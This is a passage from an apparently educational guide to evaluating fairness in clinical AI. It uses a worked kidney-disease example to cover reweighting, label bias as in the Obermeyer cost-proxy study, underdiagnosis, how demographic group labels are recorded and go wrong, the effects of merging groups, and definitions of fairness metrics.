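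Two sources can also record the same person differently. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* linked American health records from 2010 to 2021 to Census Bureau data. It found substantial differences in recorded race and ethnicity, and conclusions about health disparities depended on which source was used. Evidence for Action's summary of the study says one possible cause is that patient intake forms ask about race and ethnicity in different ways. An evaluator with access to two sources should calculate the fairness metrics with each and report both results if they differ.

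In the United States, the population figures needed for such comparisons may become harder to get. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) describes proposals to drop race and ethnicity questions from the 2030 census. Dropping them would weaken the population counts used to calculate disease rates and the benchmarks that most surveys use to check their samples. *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) warns that the change could speed up wider cuts to demographic data. Evaluators would then find it harder to tell whether a dataset included too few Black patients.

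### What reweighting can and cannot repair

When the evaluator knows how the sample differs from the target population, reweighting can correct part of the selection bias. It gives more weight to people of a kind that the data contain too few of. Suppose the 100 people with kidney disease in group B divide by neighbourhood like this:

| Neighbourhood | With kidney disease | In the data | Flagged | Weight |
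|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off | 40 | 40 | 36 | 40/40 = 1 |
| Deprived | 60 | 20 | 12 | 60/20 = 3 |

The tool flags 90% of the people in the data from better-off neighbourhoods and 60% of those from deprived ones. The unweighted sensitivity is 48 of 60, or 80%. With the weights, each person from a deprived neighbourhood counts three times:

(36 × 1 + 12 × 3) / (40 × 1 + 20 × 3) = 72/100 = 72%

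The original 80% was too high because the data over-represented the people for whom the tool works well. Group A's figure can't change nearly as much, because only 45 of its 900 people are missing.

If the evaluator knows more about people than their neighbourhood, they can use a statistical model to estimate each person's chance of being in the data, then weight that person by the inverse. Someone with a one-in-three chance gets a weight of 3. The study comparing the health of UK Biobank's volunteers with the census used weights to correct for differences in who volunteered.

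Sensitivity would be an estimated 72% if everyone in group B received a score, but the tool finds 48% of cases while 40 people have no score. A report should give both figures, since a service might expect the 72% only after bringing the missing people into the records.

The 72% estimate depends on the assumption that the 40 missing people, all from deprived neighbourhoods, resemble the 20 who are present, and the data can't confirm this. The missing people may differ in ways that nobody measured, such as working nights, speaking another language or having avoided doctors for years. If the tool would flag only 30% of them, sensitivity for the whole group would be 60%.

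The evaluator can still calculate limits without assuming anything about the missing people. Group B's sensitivity would be 48% if the tool would flag none of the 40, and 88% if it would flag all of them. The same calculation for group A gives 76% to 81%. Because group A's range falls inside group B's, the evaluator can't tell from these data which group the tool would work better for if everyone received a score.

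Reweighting fails for people who are missing from the data. Suppose ten of the 60 people in deprived neighbourhoods are homeless, and none of them is in the data. Their weight would be ten divided by zero. The evaluator can use housed people to represent them, but only by assuming that the tool works equally well for both groups. Large weights also make results unstable. For example, flagging one more of the 20 people from deprived neighbourhoods would raise the weighted sensitivity by three percentage points.

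### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Reweighting does not correct outcomes that are recorded wrongly. A model's label is the outcome it learns to predict, and label bias arises when the errors in that label differ between groups. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example. It studied a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

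The programmes were for patients with complex health needs, but the model predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. At the hospital in the study, the system automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

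Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They first checked how well the model predicted costs, which was what it was built to do. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, so the model was well calibrated for both groups, and an evaluator who checked only costs would have found almost no bias.

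They then compared patients' health at the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients had medical costs $1,801 a year lower than White patients. All the patients had insurance, but according to the paper, other barriers to care included transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, mistrust, and how doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

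To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers measured health by counting diagnosed conditions, so if doctors underdiagnosed Black patients, the true difference in health was larger than the counts suggested.

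The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in their label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above its 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
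| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. The model became modestly less accurate at predicting costs but better at finding people who were ill, which was the programme's purpose.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

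The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that a better label can remove most of this kind of bias from a model's scores, though the study did not measure whether patients' care improved.

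Obermeyer returned to the subject in June 2026 in KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast episode on how far the health care industry has come since the study. Runquist wrote in November that US health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity.

### Disease that nobody diagnosed

Diagnoses can be misleading labels, though they seem safer than costs, because a diagnosis appears in the record only if a doctor looked for the disease, recognised it and wrote it down. When doctors miss a disease more often in one group, the data label more of that group's sick members as healthy. If the tool misses the same people, the evaluator will count those failures as correct negatives.

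Suppose the health service can't afford to test everybody's kidneys. It runs the tool silently for a year, without inviting anyone, and counts people as having the disease if their doctor diagnoses it during that year. There are 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 100 of each have the disease.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Have kidney disease | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed during the year | 50 | 90 |
| Diagnosed and flagged | 45 | 72 |
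| Undiagnosed but flagged | 15 | 3 |
| Sensitivity measured against diagnoses | 45/50 = 90% | 72/90 = 80% |
| True sensitivity | 60/100 = 60% | 75/100 = 75% |

The tool works worse for women, but it seems to work better for them when measured against diagnoses. Doctors diagnosed only the women with the clearest signs of disease, who were also the easiest for the tool to spot. Another 35 women had the disease but got neither a diagnosis nor a flag from the tool, and the evaluator counted all of them as correct negatives.

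Specificity barely changes when cases are hidden, because healthy women far outnumber them. If the tool correctly leaves 720 of the 900 healthy women unflagged, true specificity is 80%. Measured against diagnoses, which count the hidden cases as healthy, it is 755 of 950, or 79.5%. A near-normal specificity is therefore no sign that the diagnoses are complete.

Running the tool silently avoids another distortion. Suppose the practices had instead invited all flagged patients for tests, and the tests had found the disease in all 60 flagged women and all 75 flagged men who had it. Doctors would still have diagnosed five unflagged women and 18 unflagged men on their own. Measured sensitivity would be 60/65, or 92%, for women and 75/93, or 81%, for men, slightly further from the true figures than with silent running.

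The gap in recorded diagnoses between women and men in Stockholm was about this large. The problem may be worse in poorer countries. Zhao and colleagues warn that doctors there often underdiagnose chronic kidney disease, code it inconsistently or record it only when it is advanced.

Laboratory results can also be biased. For more than two decades, doctors estimated kidney function with formulas whose race "correction" gave Black patients higher values than other patients with the same blood result. Joseph Alderman told the University of Birmingham that the correction made some Black patients ineligible for dialysis and transplants. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to kidney transplants for years.

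The same correction would distort an evaluation. Suppose it raises Black patients' estimates by 16%, and the cut-off for poor kidney function is 60. A Black patient with an uncorrected estimate of 55 would get a corrected one of about 64 and count as healthy. If the tool didn't flag that patient, the evaluator would record a correct negative rather than a missed case. An evaluator using old results should therefore recalculate kidney function from the original blood measurements, with one formula for everyone.

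### What dataset makers should record

Evaluators can check for these problems much more easily if whoever built the dataset has described its faults. This is the aim of the STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman and colleagues developed with more than 350 people from 58 countries. There are 29 items. Eleven are for people who use datasets, and the section on reporting covers those. The other 18 concern the documentation that should accompany a dataset, and six of them bear most directly on missing people and wrong outcomes:

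| Item | Possible problem | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2a | A group is absent | The groups present, any known missing groups, and why they are missing |
| 1.2b | Nobody knows who belongs to a group | How the dataset's makers obtained and recoded personal attributes, and the shares marked "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say" |
| 1.3c | One group's records have more gaps | How much is missing, why, whether it differs between groups, and how the makers handled it |
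| 1.3d | A device or observer measures one group less accurately | Known or possible differences between groups, and attempts to reduce them |
| 1.3e | Data collection excludes people | Where and how collection may have shut people out |
| 1.3f | The label is wrong | Who chose the label, how they produced it, and whether it is a proxy or otherwise at high risk of bias |

The example for item 1.3d is the pulse oximeter, a clip-on sensor that overestimates blood oxygen in people with darker skin. A dataset of its readings can therefore make some patients look healthier than they are. The explanation of item 1.3e describes an ethnic group with fewer scans than others. Its members may find it harder to get care, or they may live near hospitals that scan less. A tool that estimates risk partly from ethnicity may also have led to fewer of them being scanned.

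For the kidney tool, item 1.3f would require a plain statement such as "kidney disease means a diagnosis entered by a general practitioner". An evaluator who read that would know to ask about undiagnosed disease. Under the recommendations, dataset makers who don't have all the information should say what is missing and treat its absence as a limitation.

The items reflect the consensus of the people consulted, not experiments showing that better documentation makes models fairer. Documentation will also miss any problem its writers didn't notice, so the evaluator still has to check for label bias directly.

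### Checking for label bias

Evaluators can compare the label with a second outcome measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared costs with chronic conditions and blood tests. The evaluator takes people from different groups with similar scores and checks whether they are equally ill by the second measure. If they aren't, either the label or the second measure may be biased. The two measures should depend on different processes. Costs and diagnoses both depend on how often someone sees a doctor, so they could agree and both be wrong. Blood results from a survey that tested people regardless of symptoms would be a stronger comparison.

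Another is a chart review, in which clinicians read the full records of a random sample from each group without seeing the tool's scores. The people labelled healthy matter most, because underdiagnosis hides cases among them. In the example above, 950 women and 910 men had no diagnosis after a year. Suppose clinicians review 200 of each and find overlooked kidney disease in ten women and two men. Scaled up, these counts give an estimate of about 48 hidden cases among the women and nine among the men, close to the true numbers of 50 and ten. If the clinicians sample flagged and unflagged people separately, they can also estimate how many of the hidden cases the tool caught and correct the tool's measured sensitivity for each group.

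A chart review can find only disease that left some trace in the record, so the evaluator should also compare testing rates. Suppose that in the past three years practices tested the kidneys of 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and that the results were abnormal for 10% of those tested in group A and 15% of those tested in group B. The lower testing rate and higher share of abnormal results in group B suggest that doctors wait for stronger signs before testing its members, which would leave more of the group's disease undiscovered. The higher share could also mean that the disease is more common in group B, and the evaluator can't distinguish between the two explanations from these figures alone.

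A label can be unreliable even when groups are tested at equal rates. In Stockholm, doctors tested women's and men's blood about equally often, and the difference arose later, when they decided whether to record a diagnosis. The evaluator should also compare how often an abnormal result leads to a diagnosis in each group.

If these checks raise doubts, the most reliable remedy is to test a random sample of people from each group, whether or not the tool flagged them. This costs more than reading records, but it can find disease that no doctor has looked for. But if the service draws the sample from practice registers, it will still miss the 18 people in group B who are not registered with a practice.

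## Deciding which groups to evaluate

Before the health service can test a random sample of people from each group, someone has to decide which groups to sample. Evaluators often start with the columns in their dataset. Health records nearly always include age and sex, often include ethnicity, and seldom include disability, housing or the need for an interpreter. But the kidney tool could work badly for a group that the records don't identify.

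### The groups researchers usually choose

Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies from 2020 to 2024 that assessed fairness between groups in healthcare AI. They sorted the attributes that defined the groups into four kinds:

| Kind of attribute | Studies using it | Most common examples |
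|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 66 (90%) | Sex (49), race or ethnicity (47), age (26) |
| Socioeconomic | 14 (19%) | Insurance (6), income (5), education (5) |
| Clinical | 10 (14%) | Having a particular disease (3) |
| Institutional | 4 (5%) | Hospital location (2) |

Some studies used more than one kind. None used limited English proficiency or disability, although many countries' laws protect disabled people from discrimination. The search covered one database and required the phrase "bias mitigation", so it mostly found researchers who were already thinking about fairness, and others may check even less. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, by Rountree, Lin and colleagues, examined 45 prominent papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. Some compared accuracy between groups, but none evaluated a fairness metric, and one COVID-19 paper assumed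 that everyone in its data was White.

A system that gives equal results for the usual groups may still give unequal results for others. Mahamadou and colleagues cite an evaluation of a breast cancer screening system that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. The system performed fairly across race, ethnicity and age, but worse for some groups defined by features of the image or the disease.

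### What patients and clinicians noticed

To see whether people who know a tool's setting would name different groups, Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed 28 people about three AI tools at Stanford Health Care in California. They spoke to 20 clinicians, developers and patients individually and to eight more patients in two focus groups. One question was whether any patients or clinicians were more likely than others to be harmed. The answers produced 11 groups:

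| Tool | What it predicts | Groups raised |
|---|---|---|
| LabAlert | Whether a patient's next laboratory result will be stable, so that the doctor can skip the test | Patients taking blood thinners; patients with few platelets; patients having chemotherapy; dialysis patients; patients with shorter or longer stays; patients with conditions such as cancer or sepsis |
| HeartRead | Who may have hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, based on an electrocardiogram (ECG) | Young Black athletes |
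| SendOff | Who is likely to return to hospital within 30 days of leaving | Patients with limited English; patients who are poor, uninsured or homeless; patients from outside Stanford; patients with conditions such as mental illness, diabetes or frailty |

Most of these suggestions came with a reason. A clinician explained that a patient's blood count may look stable after a bleed, but doctors still want several more days of tests when they restart blood thinners. A HeartRead developer said that some ECG patterns that suggest disease in people of northern European ancestry can be normal in young Black athletes. A comparison of all Black patients with all White patients could easily miss this problem. A later section covers such combinations of attributes. For SendOff, patients who can't read their discharge instructions may take their medicines wrongly and end up back in hospital, even if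 their illness was under control when they left.

The interviews suggest which groups to evaluate, but the researchers didn't measure whether the tools worked worse for these 11 groups. The closest thing to a measurement is a developer's remark that earlier versions of SendOff had underperformed for patients with mental illness, diabetes, weakened immune systems or frailty. Interviewees can also miss problems. The clinician who raised dialysis couldn't think of any way LabAlert might be unfair to racial minorities, but it still could be. An evaluator should therefore use interviews to add to a standard list of groups, not to replace it.

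### Where group labels come from

After choosing a group, the evaluator has to find out who belongs to it. The patient may have reported the attribute that defines the group, a staff member may have assigned it, or a computer may have inferred it.

Self-report is usually the best source of data on ethnicity, gender or disability, and Alderman and colleagues recommend it wherever possible. However, people may answer differently at different times, skip the question or find no option that fits them.

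*Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) reports that clerks have often guessed patients' race from surname or appearance instead of asking, partly because asking feels intrusive. In one study it cites, 28% of respondents were uncomfortable giving this information to a clerk. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison of health records with patients' self-reports. The records correctly identified only 70.9% of Black patients and 83.8% of Hispanic patients, but they rarely gave either label to anyone else.

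In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) asked 4,333 parents in three Michigan health systems for their children's race and ethnicity. The parents' answers exactly matched the records for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the system. Merging the answers into five or six broad categories raised agreement to between 79% and 88%. Agreement was much lower for small groups. In one system, parents described 51 children as Middle Eastern, but the records listed only eight of them that way and 33 as White.

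Health records sometimes omit Native American identity and sometimes assign it wrongly. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* compared a survey with the records of 561 children in Kansas City. The survey identified 42 children as American Indian or Alaska Native, while the records identified six. All 42 also belonged to at least one other racial or ethnic group, and the records often listed only one group per child.

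Rusk, Chamberlain and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Misclassification of American Indian and Alaska Native People*, found the opposite error in a Minnesota county. Of 1,271 people with at least one record describing them as American Indian or Alaska Native, 225 (17.7%) were misclassified. Some staff had probably confused two meanings of "Indian", because 200 of the 225 needed interpreters for languages from outside North America, mainly from the Indian subcontinent and Southeast Asia. Between 8% and 23% of the misclassified people smoked in any given year, compared with 39% to 47% of those correctly classified. Leaving the errors in would have made smoking look less common among American Indian and Alaska Native people than it was.

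When nobody has recorded ethnicity, researchers sometimes infer it from names and addresses. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 40% to group A. One in 1,000 of group B's members lives in a particular neighbourhood, compared with one in 4,000 of group A's. For someone with that surname in that neighbourhood, the probability of belonging to group B is

(0.6 × 1/1,000) / (0.6 × 1/1,000 + 0.4 × 1/4,000) = 6/7, or about 86%.

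The calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. It also tends to put people in the wrong group if they changed their name at marriage, were adopted or have parents from different groups.

Such errors can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the kidney tool finds 80% of 900 cases in group A and 50% of 100 cases in group B, and the inference randomly assigns 30 cases from each group to the other. Of the 100 cases now labelled B, 70 are from group B and 30 are from group A. The tool finds 35 of the 70 and 24 of the 30, so its sensitivity for those labelled B appears to be 59%. For those labelled A it appears to be 79%, so a true gap of 30 percentage points looks like one of 20.

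If the errors aren't random, the measured gap can also be too large. The method identifies group B's members most easily in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to group B, and if those neighbourhoods also have the fewest clinics, the tool may do especially badly there. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) is about statistical corrections, but to use them an evaluator needs some evidence of how often the labels are wrong. The most direct way to get it is to ask a random sample of patients which group they belong to.

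### What merging hides

Evaluators often merge small groups because each has too few patients to analyse alone. Suppose a broad ethnic category contains 100 people with kidney disease, 80 from a large community and 20 from a small one. An AI tool detects the disease in 68 of the 80 (85%) and 10 of the 20 (50%), so its sensitivity for the merged category is 78%. If its sensitivity for the rest of the population is 80%, the evaluator will report a gap of two percentage points, although the tool misses half the cases in the small community.

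The merged figure also depends on who lives in the area. In a town where the proportions are reversed, with 20 cases in the first community and 80 in the second, the tool would find 17 + 40 = 57 of the 100 cases. Its overall sensitivity would be 57% instead of 78%, even though its sensitivity in each community is the same.

Broad race categories can also hide differences in how well real risk scores perform. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) used data from 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department, where patients could give a broad race such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian – Chinese". The researchers divided four broad categories into 26 groups, then used four measures to compare how well machine learning models predicted three outcomes, such as admission to hospital. For nine of the 12 combinations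 of outcome and measure, performance varied more between the groups within a broad category than between the broad categories.

Small groups give noisier results, which could have exaggerated this variation. The researchers checked for this by shrinking the broad categories to a similar size, and the variation within categories was still larger in the same comparisons. Some of the variation probably came from differences in how often the outcomes occurred, which affect several of the measures even when a model ranks patients equally well. The study covered only one hospital, and about 80% of its patients gave only a broad category.

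Two newer studies tested PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for estimating a person's risk of cardiovascular disease. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, groups, followed 542,848 adults in southern California for up to ten years. They divided the average predicted risk by the observed rate, so a ratio above 1 means that the equation overestimated risk. With the basic version of the equation, the results were:

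| Group | Predicted risk / observed risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| All Asian adults | 1.18 (1.14 to 1.21) |
| Korean | 1.39 (1.24 to 1.56) |
| Chinese | 1.29 (1.19 to 1.40) |
| South Asian | 1.08 (0.97 to 1.18) |
| Southeast Asian other than Vietnamese | 1.04 (0.91 to 1.19) |
| Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.95) |

American researchers have often put Asian people and Pacific Islanders in one category. This study had 14 times as many Asian adults as Pacific Islanders, so the ratio for the merged category would be roughly 1.15. A doctor who saw only that number might think the equation overestimated risk for Pacific Islanders, when it underestimated their risk.

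Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) studied 361,778 patients in northern California and concluded in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* that the equations performed well across Asian and Hispanic groups. As in the southern study, the equations overestimated risk more for Chinese patients than for Indian patients. But they also clearly overestimated risk for Filipino patients in the north, while the ratio for Filipino adults in the south was close to ideal, at 1.06. The two studies measured calibration differently, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that a finding about a small group in one health system will hold in another.

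Sometimes evaluators have to merge groups. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) used records with eight answers about race and 48 about ethnicity, but had too few patients to analyse the two together. An evaluator who has to merge groups should choose ones for whom the tool could fail in the same way. For the kidney tool, people who need an interpreter may have more in common with each other than people whose families come from the same continent.

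Merging groups to make the results look better is harder to defend. *Towards machine learning fairness in classifying multicategory causes of deaths* tested whether combining groups of cancer patients would reduce the gaps in a model's performance. One combined group was made up of people aged 33 to 60 and those aged 73 or over. Even if such a merger narrows the gap, the model's predictions for each patient stay the same.

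### "Other" and "unknown"

"Other" is often the most mixed category. In *Practice-Based Insights into Adult Genetics*, it contained 930 patients. Of these, 679 were recorded as being of "unknown" race and another 45 had declined to answer, so 78% of the category had no recorded race. *Improved breast cancer risk prediction using chromosomal-scale length variation* grouped people of unknown race with Asian, Middle Eastern and Native Hawaiian patients. In one of the Michigan health systems, the records listed 201 children as "other", but parents described 43 of them as White and 38 as Black.

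Yan and colleagues reported results separately for patients of unknown race or ethnicity, and found that PREVENT overestimated risk more for them than for any of the broad categories. These patients had a shorter average follow-up (6.6 years, compared with 8.4 for White patients), which left less time to observe heart attacks and strokes and may explain part of the difference. A report should also separate people who declined to answer from those who were never asked, because people who declined may distrust the service, while those who weren't asked may have registered on a busy day.

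### Categories that change with time and place

Official categories change too. The 1997 US federal standard used separate questions for race and Hispanic ethnicity and had five racial categories. The March 2024 revision combined the two questions and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. When a hospital adopts the new list, some patients who used to be counted as White will move to the new category, so the tool's results for White patients may change even if the tool stays the same. An evaluator comparing results across years should keep patients' original answers, publish the rule for converting them, and, if possible, calculate at least one year's results under both lists.

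Some attributes matter only in certain countries. Rountree and colleagues note that American researchers mostly record race, while many European countries record ethnicity or nationality. Alderman and colleagues point out that caste can affect health in some countries; it has little relevance elsewhere. Mahamadou and colleagues mention language and rural residence as attributes that may be critical in Africa. Insurance was the most common socioeconomic attribute in their review, but it would be of little use in a country where everyone has the same public cover.

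### Groups that records seldom identify

Medical records list diagnoses, which are a poor guide to disability. One person with multiple sclerosis may run marathons while another uses a wheelchair. Asking whether people have difficulty walking, seeing, hearing or remembering is more useful. For the kidney tool, muscle mass also matters. The usual blood test measures creatinine, a waste product of muscle. People with very little muscle produce less of it, so their kidneys can look healthier than they are. The tool might fail to flag a wheelchair user with kidney disease, and a creatinine test used to check the tool's result could miss the disease too. A test for cystatin C, which depends much less on muscle, would be a better check.

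Records with a single field for sex may not show which patients are transgender. Alderman and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes remove patients who don't fit a male or female category. The field also affects the kidney results, because the usual formula for estimating kidney function includes sex. Under the 2021 version, a 50-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL has an estimated function of about 74 if recorded as male and 55 if recorded as female. With the cut-off at 60, the same blood result can count as healthy or unhealthy. Hormone treatment can also change muscle mass, so neither estimate may be right. Separate, voluntary questions about gender and about sex recorded at birth would let an evaluator identify these patients.

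Many Indigenous communities claim the right to decide how others collect and use data about them, a principle known as data sovereignty. Canada's First Nations, for example, have principles of ownership, control, access and possession. An evaluator should agree with the community's representatives beforehand on what to analyse, who will see the results and who can publish them. An advisory board of American Indian and Alaska Native people oversaw Rusk and colleagues' study and stressed the importance of accurate race data.

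Researchers can also correct records by linking them to those of Indigenous health services. *Assessment of Racial Misclassification Among American Indian and Alaska Native Identity*, a systematic review of cancer data, reports that 82% of the articles it covered linked records to those of the Indian Health Service or tribal clinics. This method misses people who don't use those services, and the Minnesota county had no Indian Health Service clinic or hospital.

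"Migrant" is too broad to be much use as a category, since it covers both a refugee who arrived last month and a surgeon who came 30 years ago. Time since arrival and the need for an interpreter relate more directly to how the kidney tool could fail. Recent arrivals have short records, and symptoms that patients can't explain to a doctor may be missing from their notes.

Homelessness is difficult to record because a person's housing situation can change. The address on file may be a hostel, a friend's home or somewhere the person left two years ago. Asking patients about their housing and recording the date would work better than guessing from the address. Mahamadou and colleagues recommend standard fields for housing stability, interpreter use and preferred language for discharge instructions.

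### Whether to collect the attribute

The main argument for collecting sensitive information is that nobody can measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to them. If the service never asks about disability, it can't find out that the tool misses disabled people, and they will be harmed as a result.

The information can also hurt the people it describes. Alderman and colleagues cite countries where data on someone's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution. Records of immigration status could also be dangerous if the authorities obtained them. Removing names may not be enough when a group is small, because a village's only wheelchair user of a certain age is easy to recognise. Inferring the attribute doesn't solve the problem either, since it labels people without asking them, and the label may be wrong.

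Technical privacy protections help, but they can make results less accurate. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to published results so that they reveal very little about any one person. If the tool found 10 of 20 cases in a small group and the noise could change the 10 by up to three in either direction, the published sensitivity could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

It is often better to collect the attribute only for people in the test sample, because a fairness evaluation doesn't need it for anyone else. The service could give the 10,000 adults who come in for kidney tests a voluntary questionnaire, explain why it is asking, store the answers apart from their medical records and delete them after an agreed period. That would show whether the tool works for people with disabilities without creating a permanent list of them. But the service would have to ask again to monitor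 the gap in later years.

The case for collecting an attribute is strongest when the tool could plausibly fail the group and the service is prepared to act on the result and can keep the answers safe. In many places the service can't keep answers about immigration status safe, and the evaluator would learn more about the kidney tool from time since arrival and interpreter use. Using an attribute to check a model is different from giving it to the model as an input, which a later section discusses.

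### A procedure for choosing the groups

1. Begin with how the tool could fail. Follow a patient through the whole process, from the health record to the blood test, and ask who might drop out or get a wrong result at each step. For the kidney tool, a short record, an unusual muscle mass, a letter in the wrong language or a clinic without a ramp could each cause a missed case.

2. Ask clinicians and affected patients, and do it while the list can still change. The NHS Race and Health Observatory's *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026) calls for early involvement of diverse communities in the health service's use of AI. For their own recommendations, Alderman and colleagues had a committee of 12 patients and members of the public, who met every quarter and drew on their experience of health inequalities. An evaluator of the kidney tool could show such a committee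 the invitation letter and ask who would be unlikely to respond. The evaluator should also go through a standard list of attributes, such as age, sex, ethnicity, disability, language and income, to catch anything the committee didn't mention.

3. Check which attributes can be measured. For each one, find out who recorded it, how often it is missing and how well it agrees with what patients say about themselves. If the existing data are poor, decide whether to ask the people in the test sample.

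4. Fix the list, including any mergers, before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer could drop the groups for whom the tool does badly, and a critic could keep searching until a gap appeared. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

5. Record which groups were left out and why. "Too few people", "no reliable data", "unsafe to ask" and "the community declined" call for different responses, so a general remark about limited data isn't enough.

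After fixing the list, evaluators can still look for unexpected groups, which Alderman and colleagues also recommend. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an automatic search that found a group labelled "support devices, interpreter needed", for whom a medical imaging model had a sensitivity of only 37%. The label combines two characteristics, so the result alone doesn't show that language was the cause. Evaluators should report such a finding as exploratory and test it on new patients.

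For the kidney tool, part of the finished list might look like this:

| Group | How the tool could fail them | How to identify them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Doctors leave more of their disease undiagnosed | Sex in the record | Evaluate |
| People who need an interpreter | Their notes omit symptoms, or they can't read the invitation | Question at the test visit | Evaluate, merging languages |
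| People with serious mobility problems | Low muscle mass hides the disease, or they can't reach the clinic | Question at the test visit, with home visits | Evaluate, using cystatin C |
| Transgender people | The kidney formula depends on recorded sex | Voluntary question at the test visit | Too few for a separate estimate; clinicians review each case |
| Homeless people registered with a practice | The invitation never arrives | No reliable field, and few come in for tests | Not evaluated; ask a homeless health team to help recruit for the next test |
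| Migrants without legal status | They avoid care for fear of being reported | Unsafe to ask | Not evaluated; use interpreter need and time since arrival for migrants in general |

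## Choosing the metrics

After choosing the groups, the evaluator has to decide which metrics to compare between them. Candidates include the 63 fairness metrics in the published review by Matos and colleagues. The review's preprint, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (2025), counts 62 metrics in 41 studies and gives guidance on each. About half of those studies came from AI venues. Researchers have often tested the metrics in lending or criminal justice, where being flagged has very different consequences from being invited for a blood test.

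### Three questions that sort the metrics

The preprint sorts the metrics with three questions:

1. Does the metric use the recorded outcomes? Of the 62 metrics, 47 do. The other 15 compare only what the model produces, such as the share of each group that it flags.
2. Does the metric use the estimated probabilities, or the yes-or-no results after someone has applied a threshold? Thirty-three metrics need a threshold.
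3. Which kind of performance does it compare? With probabilities, the options are ranking (such as AUROC), calibration, or a mixture of the two. With a threshold, they are single measures such as sensitivity, summaries such as overall accuracy, or clinical usefulness.

The answer to question 1 depends on whether the recorded outcomes are reliable enough to use. Matos and colleagues give prostate biopsies as an example where they are. As a counterexample, they give the model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which predicted costs instead of health needs. Matos and colleagues suggest that a metric that ignores recorded outcomes might have exposed this model's bias during development.

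Comparing selection rates, the simplest metric of that kind, would probably have misled the developers. Black patients were about 12% of those in the study but 17.7% of those the system flagged automatically, so the model would have seemed to favour them. The bias appears only when equally ill patients are compared. Conditional statistical parity does this by comparing the share flagged in each group among people who are alike in some medically relevant way, such as having the same number of chronic conditions.

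### Six definitions

In the formulas below, TP (true positives) is the number of people in a group who have the disease and are flagged. FP (false positives) is the number flagged who don't have the disease, FN (false negatives) is the number with the disease who are not flagged, and TN (true negatives) is the number without the disease who are not flagged. N is the size of the group, π is the prevalence of the disease in the group, and t is the decision threshold.

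| Metric | What it compares | Formula for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (or statistical parity) | Share of people flagged | (TP + FP) / N |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and the false positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Calibration within groups | Estimated and actual risk | Of the people with an estimate of p, a share p have the disease |
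| Subgroup net benefit | Health of the group, given the tool's decisions | 1 − π + λ × [TP − FP × t/(1 − t)] / N |

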